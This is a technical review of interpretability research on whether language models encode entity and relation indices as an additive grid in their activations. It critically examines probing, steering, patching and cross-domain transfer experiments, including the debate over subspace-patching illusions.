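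When the two steps are at right angles, as here, the score also splits into a part for the entity and a part for the relation:

| Index | Entity part | Relation part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 10.0 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| 4 | | 0.7 |

Brazil's 16.3 is the sum of 10.0 for entity 2 and 6.3 for relation 2. The model can therefore find the right one of the twelve countries by matching the entity and the relation separately. The main advantage of a grid over twelve unrelated tags is that a question about the radio's design needs to supply only an entity index and a relation index, not a special tag for their combination.

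### PLS can draw a grid that is not there

A PLS plot can't show whether the activations form a grid or are twelve unrelated tags. PLS fits directions that match the entity index and the relation index. If it finds both, plotting the activations along those directions will arrange them by entity on one axis and by relation on the other, whatever their arrangement in the full space.

A perfect grid can appear even when the twelve cells have unrelated tags. Suppose each cell's tag has its own direction, at right angles to the other eleven, and all the tags are equally long. Japan and Brazil are then no closer to each other than Japan and Spain, so the tags don't reflect shared entities or relations. Yet a probe that weights each direction by that cell's entity index predicts the entity perfectly, and another set of weights does the same for the relation. PLS would need only two components to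 predict both, and the plot would be a perfect grid with an R² of 1.

A control that assigns a new random label to each token can't distinguish a grid from unrelated tags, because neither can predict the labels. A better control would give each of the twelve cells an arbitrary label and keep it the same in all 1,000 stories. Unrelated tags would predict these labels perfectly, but a flat grid would have an average R² of only 2/11, or about 0.18, because its two dimensions capture only two of the eleven independent ways in which twelve cells can differ.

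PCA is more informative than PLS for the same reason. If the tags were unrelated, the differences between the cells would be spread evenly over eleven directions, and five PCA directions could recover on average at most 5/11 of the variation in either index. If a few PCA directions predicted the indices nearly perfectly, that would count strongly against unrelated tags. Dai and colleagues plotted the PCA results next to the PLS results, but their claim of a near-perfect fit with a few components refers to PLS.

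The most direct test measures how much of the variation between the twelve cells' average activations can be explained by the sum of an entity part and a relation part. It does not use the indices' numerical values. The sum explains all of the variation for a true grid but only 5/11, or 45 percent, for unrelated tags. This is because twelve cells can differ in eleven independent ways, and the sum covers five of them, two for the three entities and three for the four relations.

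*Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* reports this figure, which Dai and colleagues don't give, for a much simpler network. The network was a two-layer transformer that learned to perfectly solve an artificial task of retrieving facts by entity and relation. Its first layer wrote an address for the entity and relation at each fact, and its second layer found the matching address and retrieved the content. A sum of two parts explained 99.8 percent of the variance in the addresses. A transformer can therefore learn an almost perfectly additive code, although results from a small network trained on a single task may not apply to a language model trained on ordinary text.

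The model might instead number the facts with a single count. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* models the activation at the end of a question as an offset for the text plus an address for the fact, and numbers the facts in the order they are mentioned. The boot text would then have twelve addresses in a row. If this chain curves through enough dimensions, a linear probe can recover both indices, and a PLS plot will again look like a grid.

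The two accounts predict different step sizes. In lists of up to eight facts, neighbouring addresses were closer together later in the list. If the same happened with twelve, the step from Mexico to Jordan (facts 1 and 2) would be longer than the step from Sweden to Argentina (facts 9 and 10). In a grid, the two steps would be the same, because both go from manufacture to design. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* also reports that the effects of changing the person and changing the relation in a question don't simply add up, and that the fact addresses predict how they interact. This is evidence against a grid at the end of the question, but it doesn't settle whether there is one at the attributes, where Dai and colleagues fitted theirs.

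### Token position and the meaning of the relations

The indices also coincide with simpler features of the stories. In the examples that Dai and colleagues print for the five domains, the attributes appear in the same order as in the table, entity by entity and relation by relation. In the boot story, the country for entity e and relation r is therefore number 4(e − 1) + r of the 12 countries. In the template version, each country also has a fixed token position, because every word from the lists is a single token. The rewriting by GPT-4o-mini weakens this connection but does not remove it.

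A straight-line fit using only a country's place in the order, from 1 to 12, gives an R² of 0.90 for the entity index and 0.10 for the relation index. A high score for the entity index is therefore weak evidence of anything beyond position in the text. The relation index restarts at 1 with every new entity, so predicting it requires information that also restarts, such as the distance from the product's name.

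These figures would be a stricter baseline than random labels. *Legible Failures* (2026) uses a similarly strict baseline for lists of eight entities and their tasks. Its baseline is 12.5 percent, the rate for guessing among the eight tasks in the text, instead of 4 percent, the rate for guessing among all 25 possible tasks. A similar test for the grid would measure how much better the activations predict the indices than token position and distance from the entity do.

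Results from other tasks make it less likely that token position explains everything. In the 2024 experiments with boxes, the entity index followed order of mention rather than token position. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026) exchanged the positional information of two entities, and the model's answers hardly changed. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* added filler between the facts to separate order from token distance. In the Qwen model, a vector meant to redirect the answer selected the fact at the right place in the order 72 percentage points more often than the fact at the right distance. The gap was smaller in Gemma and Llama. None of these tests involved a relation index at the attribute.

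Other models bind by position alone. The text-only model in *Seeing to Generalize* copied position indices from token to token, and probes found no trace of an item's colour or shape at the item's token. The model failed on longer sequences, where the position indices were unfamiliar.

The relation index has a further confound that the entity index does not. The products change from story to story, but the tables for a domain always list the same four relations in the same order. In all 1,000 stories about products, relation 2 is "designed in", so a probe that detects the idea of design would predict the relation index perfectly without any information about order. Meaning probably plays some part, because Dai and colleagues found that attributes with similar relations lie close together in the subspace. They also shuffled the relations of the second and third products, which separates a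 relation from its place in the sentence, but "designed in" remains relation 2. To separate order from meaning, some stories would have to introduce the first product's design before its manufacture, so that "designed in" became relation 1.

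## Testing whether the model uses the grid

To test whether the model uses the indices that PLS can decode, Dai and colleagues changed activations within the fitted subspace and checked how the model's answers changed. The test required a question that the model could not answer just by matching words.

### A question that does not name the relation

In one story, Sean hails from Phoenix and resides in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and is now living in Berlin. The direct question "Jose is now living in?" repeats the story's wording. Language models have induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current words and copy what came next. These heads could produce "Berlin" without any record of entities and relations.

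The researchers therefore used a one-shot query, which gives one example and leaves the relation unstated: "Based on the context, given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?" Sean lives in Perm, so the answer is Berlin, where Jose lives.

The query still contains Jose's name, so the model can find his cities by looking for "Jose" in the story. The query also doesn't require the model to use order, because the model could recognise Perm as a place of residence and look for Jose's place of residence without representing residence as relation 2.

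### Moving an attribute across the plane

The first experiment moves an attribute's activation around the plane of the first two PLS directions. Dai and colleagues sampled 10,000 points p from the range that the activations cover. For each attribute in 50 stories, they shifted its activation in the story and asked the question to which it is the answer:

h\* = h + α·Wᵀ(p − W·h)

They then recorded the attribute's logit at every point. Labelling each point with the attribute that has the highest logit there gives a map divided into regions. The regions formed a rough grid, with one cell for each pair of entity and relation, and the logits fell smoothly away from the cells' centres. Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B both produced these grids, although some cells were missing.

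The maps are weaker evidence for cells than they look. The size of the shift is proportional to the distance between p and the attribute's own location, so an attribute stays where it is when p is its own location. Suppose that moving it in any direction simply makes the model worse at answering:

logit(p) = L − k‖p − c‖²

Here c is the attribute's own location, L its logit without a shift, and k the rate at which the logit falls. If L and k are the same for all twelve attributes, the attribute with the nearest c has the highest logit at any point. The map is then a Voronoi diagram whose centres PLS has already arranged in a grid. It would therefore show cells even if an attribute that moved into another cell never became the answer to that cell's question. The map does show that the model's answers depend on the attribute's position in the plane.

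The paper gives α as −0.4 for this experiment. In the printed formula, a negative α moves the activation away from p. In the made-up grid with Brazil at (4, 3) and France at (4, 5), choosing France's centre as p would move Brazil to (4, 2.2), toward Japan. The minus sign may be a misprint or come from a different convention in the code. Under the simple formula for the logits, the map would look the same with either sign, because only the distance matters.

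A better test would keep the question fixed and move a different country into the cell. If Brazil's activation is moved to Japan's cell, Brazil should become a likely answer when the model is asked where the radio was manufactured. Damaging the activation would not have this effect.

The missing cells also have more than one possible explanation. In Qwen3-8B's map for the domain of spouses, children, teachers and bosses, for example, the cell for entity 3 and relation 1 is missing. Dai and colleagues suggest that they sampled too few points, chose unsuitable settings or used too few dimensions. The logit curves of several attributes overlap in the plane, which supports the explanation that they used too few dimensions. An attribute can also lose its cell because the model is less confident about it. If its L is lower than a neighbour's by more than k times the squared distance between their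 centres, the neighbour has the higher logit even at the attribute's centre.

### Stretching the grid

The second experiment compares a change within the subspace with a change along random directions:

h\* = h + α·Wᵀ(W·h)

h\* = h + α·W_randᵀ(W·h)

If the rows of W are at right angles and have length 1, the first formula multiplies each coordinate in the subspace by 1 + α, which stretches the grid away from the origin. The second formula adds the same coordinates along the rows of a random matrix. In both models, as α grew, accuracy fell sharply with the first formula but hardly at all with the second.

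The comparison is fair only if the two shifts have the same length, which depends on the scale of the matrices. The paper describes W_rand only as randomly generated. If its entries came from a standard normal distribution without rescaling, each row would be about √4096 = 64 units long, and the random shift would be much larger than the one along the grid, making the control stricter than necessary. If the entries were very small, the random shift would be too weak to serve as a useful control.

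The cell account also predicts which errors the model will make. Suppose a question points to Brazil's centre at (4, 3), and setting α = 1 doubles the coordinates of all twelve countries but leaves the question's point where it was. Brazil moves to (8, 6), at a squared distance of 25 from that point. Mexico moves from (1, 1) to (2, 2), at a squared distance of 5, the smallest of the twelve, so the model should answer Mexico. Dai and colleagues report accuracy but not which wrong answers the model gave, so their results don't test this prediction.

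### From the example to the answer

The remaining interventions concern the query. Applied to the text about the boot, the radio and the chair, a one-shot query could read "given like boot to Mexico, radio to", and the answer would be Japan. The proposed retrieval then has four steps:

1. At "Mexico" in the query, the model extracts relation index 1, because Mexico is where the boot was manufactured.
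2. At "radio" in the query, it extracts entity index 2.
3. The last token, "to", receives both indices. Together they specify the cell (2, 1).
4. The model searches the story for the attribute with the same indices and retrieves "Japan".

In the lookback account's terms, the last token holds the pointer and "Japan" holds the matching address. The small network in *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* retrieves facts in a similar way, and patching its addresses switched its predictions to a competing fact.

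Dai and colleagues tested the first three steps by steering. They shifted activations in layers 10 to 20 by the average step from one index to the next, with a separate W for each kind of token. For the boot text, the predictions would be:

| Token that they steer | Change in index | Original answer | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mexico" in the query | relation 1 to 2 | Japan | Brazil |
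| "radio" in the query | entity 2 to 3 | Japan | Sweden |
| "to", the last token | relation 1 to 2 | Japan | Brazil |
| "to", the last token | entity 2 to 3 | Japan | Sweden |

In a short version of the paper from March 2026, Dai and colleagues trace one example, a story about a table and a brush. The table is manufactured in Australia and designed in Italy. The story then reverses the order, with the brush designed in France and manufactured in China. The query is "given like table to Australia, brush to", so the original answer is China. Shifting "Australia" in the query from relation 1 (manufacture) to relation 2 (design) makes the last token collect relation 2 and entity 2 (the brush), and the answer changes to France.

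This example is more informative because the order is reversed for the brush. If the model only counted the countries after each product, it would count Australia as the first for the table and France as the first for the brush. It would then answer France before steering and China afterward, the opposite of what the example shows. The researchers also steered the relation index at the last token across a set of stories in which the later products' relations were shuffled, and the logits again changed in the expected directions.

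Shuffling still doesn't separate the order of the relations from their meaning, so the average step from relation 1 to relation 2 also contains the average difference between manufacture and design. If the model matches relations by meaning, adding that difference should also change the model's answer from China to France.

### What the steering results measure

Steering lowered the logit of the original answer and raised that of the expected answer in all five domains and both models. However, the main results do not include how often the model switched to the expected answer.

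Steering can raise the expected answer's score just by erasing the relation. Suppose that steering "Mexico" does this and leaves the entity intact. The radio's four countries would then be equally likely, and Brazil's probability might rise from near 0 to 25 percent while Japan's fell from near 100 to 25 percent. Both changes match the predicted pattern, but France and Canada would rise just as much as Brazil. Ruling this out requires results for all four of the radio's countries. For entity steering, the corresponding comparison is between the three products' countries of manufacture.

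The scale of the results is also unclear. In the short version, the axis labelled "Logit Score" runs only from 0 to 0.8. Logits have no such limits, so the values could be probabilities or rescaled logits.

Dai and colleagues chose the steering strength α by searching between 0.4 and 1.6. This range is somewhat reassuring because α = 1 corresponds to one average step. But the shifts could add up to more than one step if the researchers added them at every layer from 10 to 20, because the residual stream carries each addition forward. They do not mention using separate stories to choose α and to measure its effect, so the reported changes may be somewhat larger than they would be on new stories.

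The model may also find the answer through other mechanisms, such as the lexical and reflexive ones that Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe. Dai and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but did not measure how much other mechanisms contribute.

### The attention heads involved

To find the attention heads that supply the indices to the last token, the researchers wrote a second version of each story. In the one about Sean and Jose, each man's two cities trade places. Sean is now from Perm and lives in Phoenix, while Jose is from Berlin and lives in Austin. The query is still "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to", and the answer is still Berlin, but the last token should now contain relation index 1 instead of 2.

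They patched the output of one head at a time from the second version into the first. If a head carries only the word "Berlin", the patch changes nothing. If it carries the relation index, the patch should push the model toward Jose's birthplace in the first version, Austin, and lower the logit for Berlin. The score for each head is the relative change in that logit:

score = (logit after patching − original logit) / original logit

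In 300 examples for each domain, few heads had high scores, and most of those were in the middle layers. By this formula, a head that carries the index should have a negative score, so the ranking presumably uses the size of the change.

Dai and colleagues then removed heads in order of score by replacing their outputs with averages. Accuracy fell steeply, much faster than when they removed random heads. The patching test is stronger evidence linking these heads to the index, because removing a head also removes everything else it carries. Removing only the part of each head's output that lies in the grid's subspace would be more informative. The researchers also do not explain how the model creates the indices.

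### Can patching a subspace mislead?

Steering assumes that if a change along some direction alters the answer as predicted, the model normally uses that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that this can be wrong. Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input x to its output y:

h = (x, 0, x), y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

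The output doesn't depend on the first unit. The second could affect the output, but it is dormant because it is always 0. Without patching, only the third unit determines the output. Suppose we patch the run with x = 1 from the run with x = 5, but only along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the first two units. This adds (2, 2, 0) to (1, 0, 1), giving (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. The patch produces the output for x = 5 without changing the third unit, because it uses the difference in the first unit between the two runs to activate the dormant second unit.

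Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. The model reads that Mary and John went to the store and that John gave a bottle of milk to someone, and it should continue with "Mary". The researchers used distributed alignment search to find directions that carry the order of the two names. One direction was in the residual stream after layer 8 (counting from 0), and the other was among the 3,072 hidden units of that layer's MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. The MLP's output has only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activations cannot affect anything later. They patched along each direction, then removed the part that later components ignore and patched again:

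| What they patched | Reduction in the logit difference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual-stream direction without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual-stream activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The logit difference is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's, so a reduction of more than 100 percent means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average. Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on a part that should do nothing, whereas the residual-stream direction worked almost as well with that part removed. For the residual stream, "ignored" means ignored by three particular attention heads, since every direction can affect some later layer. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual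 stream less prone to the problem because every update to a token has to pass through it.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that such directions are real features of how a network represents information, and that the test for illusions also rejects good explanations. They apply the test to the third unit of the small network, which both sides regard as the right answer. The unit's direction is (0, 0, 1). Removing the ignored part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and the patch then raises the output to 1.8 instead of 5.

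That result depends on not rescaling the shorter vector. Rescaling it to length 1 makes the output 5 again. But the misleading direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, because the output depends on only one direction in the hidden space. The small network therefore can't show whether the test distinguishes good directions from bad ones. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in this network, so the case for an illusion depends more on GPT-2.

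Wu and colleagues find the evidence from GPT-2 weak because the MLP direction switched so few answers. They also show how the logit measure can exaggerate an effect. If the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference shrinks by about half, but the model still gives the same answer. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one answer, so a component can matter without switching the answer by itself.

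In experiments on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues fitted a direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues also object to this, arguing that such a direction may only return the answer it was fitted to, and that researchers should fit directions on many examples and test them on others. Makelov and colleagues did test on new names and sentences in the task with Mary and John.

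The two groups agree on much of the evidence. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search in GPT-2, the residual-stream direction switched about 70 percent of answers and the MLP direction about 4 percent. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024). That version's abstract attributes the illusions to "naïve approaches" to subspace interventions.

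### How the dispute bears on the grid

Dormant directions are unlikely to explain the steering results for the grid. Distributed alignment search chooses a direction for its effect on the output, so it can include a dormant direction that produces the desired effect. PLS uses only the activations and the indices, so a direction along which the activations don't vary gets no weight except by chance. PLS may include directions that the model doesn't use, but these would only weaken the effect of steering.

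Steering at the last token also closely resembles the successful case in GPT-2, since it changes the residual stream at the token that produces the answer. The argument is weaker for a country or product earlier in the text, because attention may already have copied its index to other tokens. Patching attention heads avoids the dispute because it replaces each head's whole output rather than a selected subspace.

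The criteria in Wu and colleagues' reply are harder for the grid experiments to meet. The stretching and head-removal tests measure whether answers change, but not whether they change to the predicted ones. The steering results include only the predicted answer's score, at a steering strength chosen by search. Counting how often steering changes "Japan" to "Brazil" in new stories, with the strength fixed in advance, would meet both criteria.

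## How far the grid carries over to other relations, texts and models

In the steering tests, Dai and colleagues fitted a separate subspace for each domain, which leaves open whether the five domains share one grid. To test this, they applied a projection from one domain to activations from another. They also varied the layout of the stories, including the order of the facts and the distance between mentions of the same product.

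Most of these tests measure decoding and give R² values between 0.45 and 0.95. The table converts such values into the share of attributes that a probe would place in the right cell of a three-by-four grid if both indices had the same R² and the errors were independent and normally distributed. Guessing would place 8 percent of attributes correctly.

| R² | Typical error in the relation index | Attributes in the right cell |
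|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.25 places | 96% |
| 0.80 | 0.50 places | 68% |
| 0.45 | 0.83 places | 43% |

### One domain's projection in another domain

To test transfer between domains, Dai and colleagues fitted a projection with 15 components in one domain, such as products and countries, and used it to predict the indices in another, such as people and jobs. If all domains shared one grid, R² would stay near 1. In the short version of their paper, from March 2026, they report typical R² values between 0.45 and 0.8, which they call a moderate level of generality. They conclude that a single grid for all domains is unlikely.

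Even partial transfer is evidence that the probe detects something besides a relation's meaning. "Designed in" and "dream job" have little in common except that each is the second relation in its domain, so a probe that detected only the idea of design would not work on a story about jobs.

But the relation index may account for little of the transfer. The software library that the researchers used averages R² over the two indices by default. If the reported R² is this average, predicting the entity index perfectly and the relation index with an R² of 0 would give a score of 0.5. The low end of the range could therefore occur even if the relation index did not transfer. A score of 0.8 would require an R² of at least 0.6 for the relation index.

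Relations at the same index also have similar meanings in some domains. The fourth relation is negative for products ("banned in"), cities ("dislikes") and jobs ("disliked job"), but positive for objects ("likes best"). Transfer between jobs and objects therefore tests order more cleanly than transfer between jobs and cities. Because all five domains use the same layout, a probe that relied on an attribute's place in the text would work in each of them.

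### What the translation vectors contribute

Dai and colleagues then tested whether the domains have similar grids in different parts of activation space. For each cell, they computed the average difference between the source domain (1) and the target domain (2):

Δ(e, r) = μ₁(e, r) − μ₂(e, r)

Here μ is the average activation for entity index e and relation index r. The paper adds this translation vector to every target activation in that cell, then applies the source domain's projection. R² improved in both models, and its abstract describes the vectors as "enabling cross-context transfer".

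The improvement is weak evidence for that, because each cell has its own vector. Write a target activation as the average for its cell plus a remainder ε that differs from story to story:

h₂ = μ₂(e, r) + ε

h₂ + Δ(e, r) = μ₁(e, r) + ε

The target domain's average cancels, and the source domain's average for the same cell replaces it. The source projection recovers the indices well from μ₁(e, r), so it will recover them correctly here unless the remainder interferes. This would work even if the target domain's activations contained no indices, because all twelve averages μ₂ would then be the same and the translation vectors would add the source domain's grid. To choose the right vector for an attribute, the researchers also have to know its entity and relation, which the probe is supposed to determine.

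The researchers compared the translation vectors with several alternatives: random vectors, vectors with a randomised direction or length, a learned matrix that maps activations from one domain to the other, and the translation vector without the target activation. All performed worse overall. The comparison with random vectors can't show whether the translation vectors work through transfer or leaked labels, because random vectors contain neither a shift between domains nor the answer. The matrix is a better comparison, since it is the same for all cells and doesn't depend on knowing the label of the activation it maps. But it has about 17 million entries and may have done worse just because it was poorly fitted.

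In some cases, the indices could be decoded better from the translation vector alone than from the target activations, and Dai and colleagues accept that the vector may contain information about the index. They attribute this to superposition, the idea that a network encodes different features in overlapping directions. But they consider this explanation only partially supported, because decoding from the vector alone worked worse in other cases, such as from objects to cities and from jobs to cities.

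Those cases don't count against leakage. Suppose that the source projection recovers a fraction λ of each step in the target domain, so that its output rises by λ instead of 1 from one index to the next. Applied to the translation vector alone, it then gives steps of 1 − λ. Ignoring the remainder and any constant offset, the R² values would be:

| λ | Target activations alone | Translation vector alone | Both added |
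|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 1.00 |

The vector alone does worse wherever the projection transfers well. The sum is perfect in every row because the vector supplies any missing part of the index.

A single vector for all twelve cells would be a real test of transfer:

Δ = mean(h₁) − mean(h₂)

The shift can be computed from the average activation in each domain, without any indices. It moves the whole grid without changing its shape or orientation, so it would bring R² close to 1 only if the two grids had the same axes and step sizes. In the example with λ = 0.5, it would leave R² at 0.75. It could still raise R² considerably if the grids differ mainly in location. A constant error of one place lowers R² by 0.8 for the relation index when there are four relations, and by 1.5 for the entity index when there are three entities.

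In the appendix on superposition, the derivation uses a translation that depends only on the two domains, so all cells share it. But the experiments use a different translation vector for each cell, and the paper reports no result for a shared one. The cross-domain tests also cover only decoding. Feng and Steinhardt went further in 2023, when they used tags from sentences about fruit to restore a model's answers about capitals. The equivalent for the grid would be to steer answers about jobs with a step measured in stories about products.

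### Shuffled and shortened stories

Within a domain, Dai and colleagues changed how the stories present the second and third entities but not the first. In one story, Eric is from Portland, lives in Boston, loves Dallas and dislikes Chicago. In the shuffled version, Dallas comes first, then Boston, Portland and Chicago. The ablated version leaves out Boston and Chicago. The labels stay the same, so Dallas still has relation index 3.

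A projection fitted on the original stories predicted the indices in the changed ones with an R² of around 0.8, and projections fitted on the changed stories did about as well on the originals. The results were similar in all five domains and both models. When plotted, the activations still formed a rough grid, although individual points moved.

These scores are too high for the relation index to reflect only an attribute's place after the name. If it did, and every shuffled story swapped the first and third relations, as Eric's does, the average R² would be 0.47 even with a perfect entity index. If the order were random, it would be 0.33.

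By the conversion above, the drop from nearly 1 to 0.8 would still put about a third of the attributes in the wrong cell, so position in the sentence may contribute to the original fit.

The researchers present the test as a choice between the order in which relations are first introduced and the order of the tokens. They leave out a third possibility, the meaning of the relations. Shuffling only the later entities can't separate meaning from order of introduction, so a probe that recognises residence would also pass the test.

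### Thirteen patterns of facts

In the original stories, every entity has every relation. To find out whether the grid depends on this regularity, the researchers wrote stories in 13 patterns that leave some cells empty, with 1,000 stories for each. In one story that follows pattern 6, Lee was born in Split and lives in Hamilton, Rick loves Perm and dislikes Houston, and Ian was born in Portland and dislikes Austin:

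| | Lee | Rick | Ian |
|---|---|---|---|
| **born in** | Split | | Portland |
| **lives in** | Hamilton | | |
| **loves** | | Perm | |
| **dislikes** | | Houston | Austin |

Perm is the first city after Rick's name but has relation index 3. With a separate fit for each pattern, R² was around 0.95 for cities and countries.

A good fit within one pattern is limited evidence, because a probe could achieve it by memorising which cell goes with each position in the text. In pattern 6, for example, the third city is always in cell (2, 3). Transfer between patterns is a stricter test, because the third city in pattern 4 is in cell (2, 2), and a probe that had memorised the cells for pattern 6 would get it wrong. Dai and colleagues found that most projections transferred well.

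The exceptions involve patterns 1 to 3, which have four facts each and never repeat a relation. In pattern 1, the cells are (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (3, 4). A single count from 1 to 4 gives the relation index exactly and accounts for 89 percent of the variance in the entity index, so one direction is enough for an average R² of about 0.95. These patterns therefore can't show whether there is a grid.

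Projections transferred poorly between the simplest patterns and richer ones, such as pattern 13, in both directions. Transfer from pattern 13 was strong again when the researchers decoded only the relation index, which suggests that the entity index caused the poor transfer. They think this happens because the entity index is redundant in patterns 1 to 3, where the relation alone identifies the attribute.

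Redundancy can explain why a projection fitted on the simplest patterns fails on others, because PLS can fit the simplest patterns without a separate direction for entities. It doesn't explain well why a projection fitted on other patterns fails on the simplest ones. When a model processes Lee's birthplace, it has no access to the later text, which may mention another birthplace, so it can't leave out the entity index only in texts where the index turns out to be unnecessary.

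Length is another possible cause. In pattern 13, the third person's cities are the seventh to ninth in the text, while in pattern 1 they are the third and fourth. A probe trained on pattern 13 that inferred the entity from an attribute's place in the text would have an R² of −0.85 for the entity index in pattern 1.

### Products that come up again later

The strongest evidence against a code based on position in the text comes from stories that leave a product and return to it. One story first lists where each product is crafted: the window in Australia, the glass in Mexico and the keyboard in China. It then lists where the window is designed, exported and banned, followed by the same details for the glass and the keyboard. Two other versions give two or three facts about each product before moving to the next.

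These changes break the close link between an attribute's place in the text and its entity index. The values below show how well a straight-line fit to that place would predict each index. They follow from the order of the facts in the printed examples and are not results from the paper:

| Facts about each product before the text moves on | R² for the entity index | R² for the relation index |
|---|---|---|
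| All four | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| One | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Two | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Three | 0.35 | 0.51 |

Dai and colleagues again found high R² scores with a few components in both models. A projection fitted on one version worked almost as well on the others, including the original. Such transfer would be hard to achieve with a probe that relied on place alone, because its best weights would be quite different for each version.

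The result also shows that the entity index doesn't just record the most recently introduced product. When the text returns to the window, the keyboard is the newest product, but "Germany", where the window is designed, still has the window's index. This agrees with the 2024 experiments on boxes, in which repeating a statement about a box did not create a new index.

### Order, meaning or both

To test directly for meaning, Dai and colleagues wrote stories in which some relations were near-synonyms. In one story, Bob works as a coach, serves as an editor, hates being a guard and dislikes being a student. The first two relations have similar meanings, and so do the last two. In other stories, three relations are similar and one is different.

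They projected the attributes onto four components fitted on the original stories and measured the cosine similarity between the results (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles). "Coach" and "editor" were similar to each other and different from "guard" and "student". The similarities also followed the intended grouping in the other stories, for jobs, cities and countries, in both models. An index that recorded only the order would place the four attributes the same way regardless of their relations.

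A random projection gave a less clear pattern, but randomly projecting onto four dimensions distorts similarities considerably, with a typical error of about 1/√4, or 0.5, for two unrelated vectors. The same groups might be clearly visible in the full activations, so this comparison doesn't show that the grid's subspace is special in containing meaning.

The test suggests that the projection partly captures the meaning of relations. In the original stories about jobs, a person's current job is relation 1 and the disliked job is relation 4. If the projection responds to these two meanings, it would put "coach" and "editor" near relation 1 and "guard" and "student" near relation 4. The paper draws much the same conclusion, that similar relations lead to "similar indices". This is hard to reconcile with its definition of the relation index as an order number.

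Evidence for order comes from the partial transfer between domains and from plain tables. Dai and colleagues also gave the models tables that name the relations only in the header and list a product and its four countries in each row. The activations again formed a rough grid, and steering changed the logits as before. In a row such as "boot Mexico Jordan Turkey India", no word next to "Jordan" marks it as the country of design. The model could identify the relation by the country's position in the row, although it could then also look up the meaning in the header.

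The relation axis therefore probably reflects both the order in which a story introduces the relations and their meaning, in unknown proportions. Measuring the proportions would require stories that introduce the relations in varying orders, so that a relation's position is uncorrelated with its meaning, and each country would need a label for both.

### Real documents

All the stories come from templates or GPT-4o-mini. To test whether the indices also appear in human-written text, Dai and colleagues used Re-DocRED, a collection of Wikipedia passages in which annotators have marked the relations between entities. In a passage about the politician Bill Cole, his date of birth has the label (1, 1), "American" (1, 2), "Republican" (1, 3) and "West Virginia Senate" (1, 4). Where an attribute has several tokens, the researchers averaged the activations of those tokens.

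The researchers fitted a projection on the training documents and tested it on others, ranked by their similarity to the training set as measured by a separate language model. R² was highest for the 50 most similar documents and lower for groups of 50 from the middle and bottom of the ranking. They conclude that the signal "could be identified" in real text that resembles the training examples.

An index that records only order shouldn't depend this much on the topic. The probe may instead be detecting what a relation means, since documents of the same kind tend to present their facts in the same order. Encyclopedia biographies, for example, usually begin with the date of birth and continue with nationality and occupation. A probe trained on them could learn that dates of birth have relation index 1, which would work on other biographies but fail on an article about a battle or an album.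 The grids could also lie in different places in different kinds of documents, as the paper's account of translation vectors would suggest. The Re-DocRED test can't separate these explanations. It also doesn't show that the models use the indices in these documents, because the researchers did not steer the models on them.

### The comparison with the Hessian method

The experiment with the nurse and the CEO also tests the projection as a monitoring tool, because Feng and colleagues had used the same task for their Hessian subspace. In one text, the nurse lives in Singapore and the CEO in Canada. The person living in Singapore is male and the person living in Canada is female. The CEO is therefore linked to "female" in two steps, through Canada.

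Dai and colleagues used the same model, Tulu-2-13B, and estimated the figures for the two older methods from bar plots:

| Texts | Asking the model | Hessian subspace | Grid projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the stereotype | 1.00 | about 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Go against the stereotype | 0.56 | about 0.83 | 0.94 |

The two-point difference in the first row is within the margin of error for 400 texts, even before allowing for the difficulty of reading values from a plot. The 11-point difference in the second row is a real improvement in accuracy.

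However, a supervised probe has an advantage here because the methods did not have the same information. Dai and colleagues fitted their projection on labelled texts that used the same template with different words for the people, while the Hessian subspace came from texts about which country people live in and had to carry over to gender. In the printed example, the two sentences about gender also follow the order in which the text introduces the people. If all the texts do this, a probe could pick the second person just because "female" comes second. The comparison involves only two entities and no relation index, so it provides little evidence about the grid.

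### The range of the evidence

The main results come from two models with about 8 billion parameters each and from grids of at most twelve cells. Larger grids could behave differently, because Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that order is a weak cue in the middle of long lists. The grid is also untested in the much larger models that companies were releasing by 2026.

The facts in these stories never change. If a story later moved production of the radio from Japan to Egypt, the model would have to replace the content of a cell or mark the old fact as out of date. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* gives some reason to doubt that models replace the content. It probed Llama-3.1-70B's activation at the last token and found no consistent record of the current contents of all the boxes. A model may instead work out the current state of one box when a question requires it,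 in which case a static grid would be only part of the mechanism.

No independent group seems to have repeated the grid experiments in a large language model by early October 2026. The closest parallel is the small network in *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers*, whose addresses are almost exactly the sum of an entity part and a relation part. Results from this network also suggest that a search using sparse autoencoders could miss a grid in a language model. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and researchers use these features as a list of what a model represents. The autoencoders rebuilt the small network's activations well enough for it to solve its task perfectly, but none of their features corresponded cleanly to the joint address of an entity and a relation.

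### Binding in models that process images

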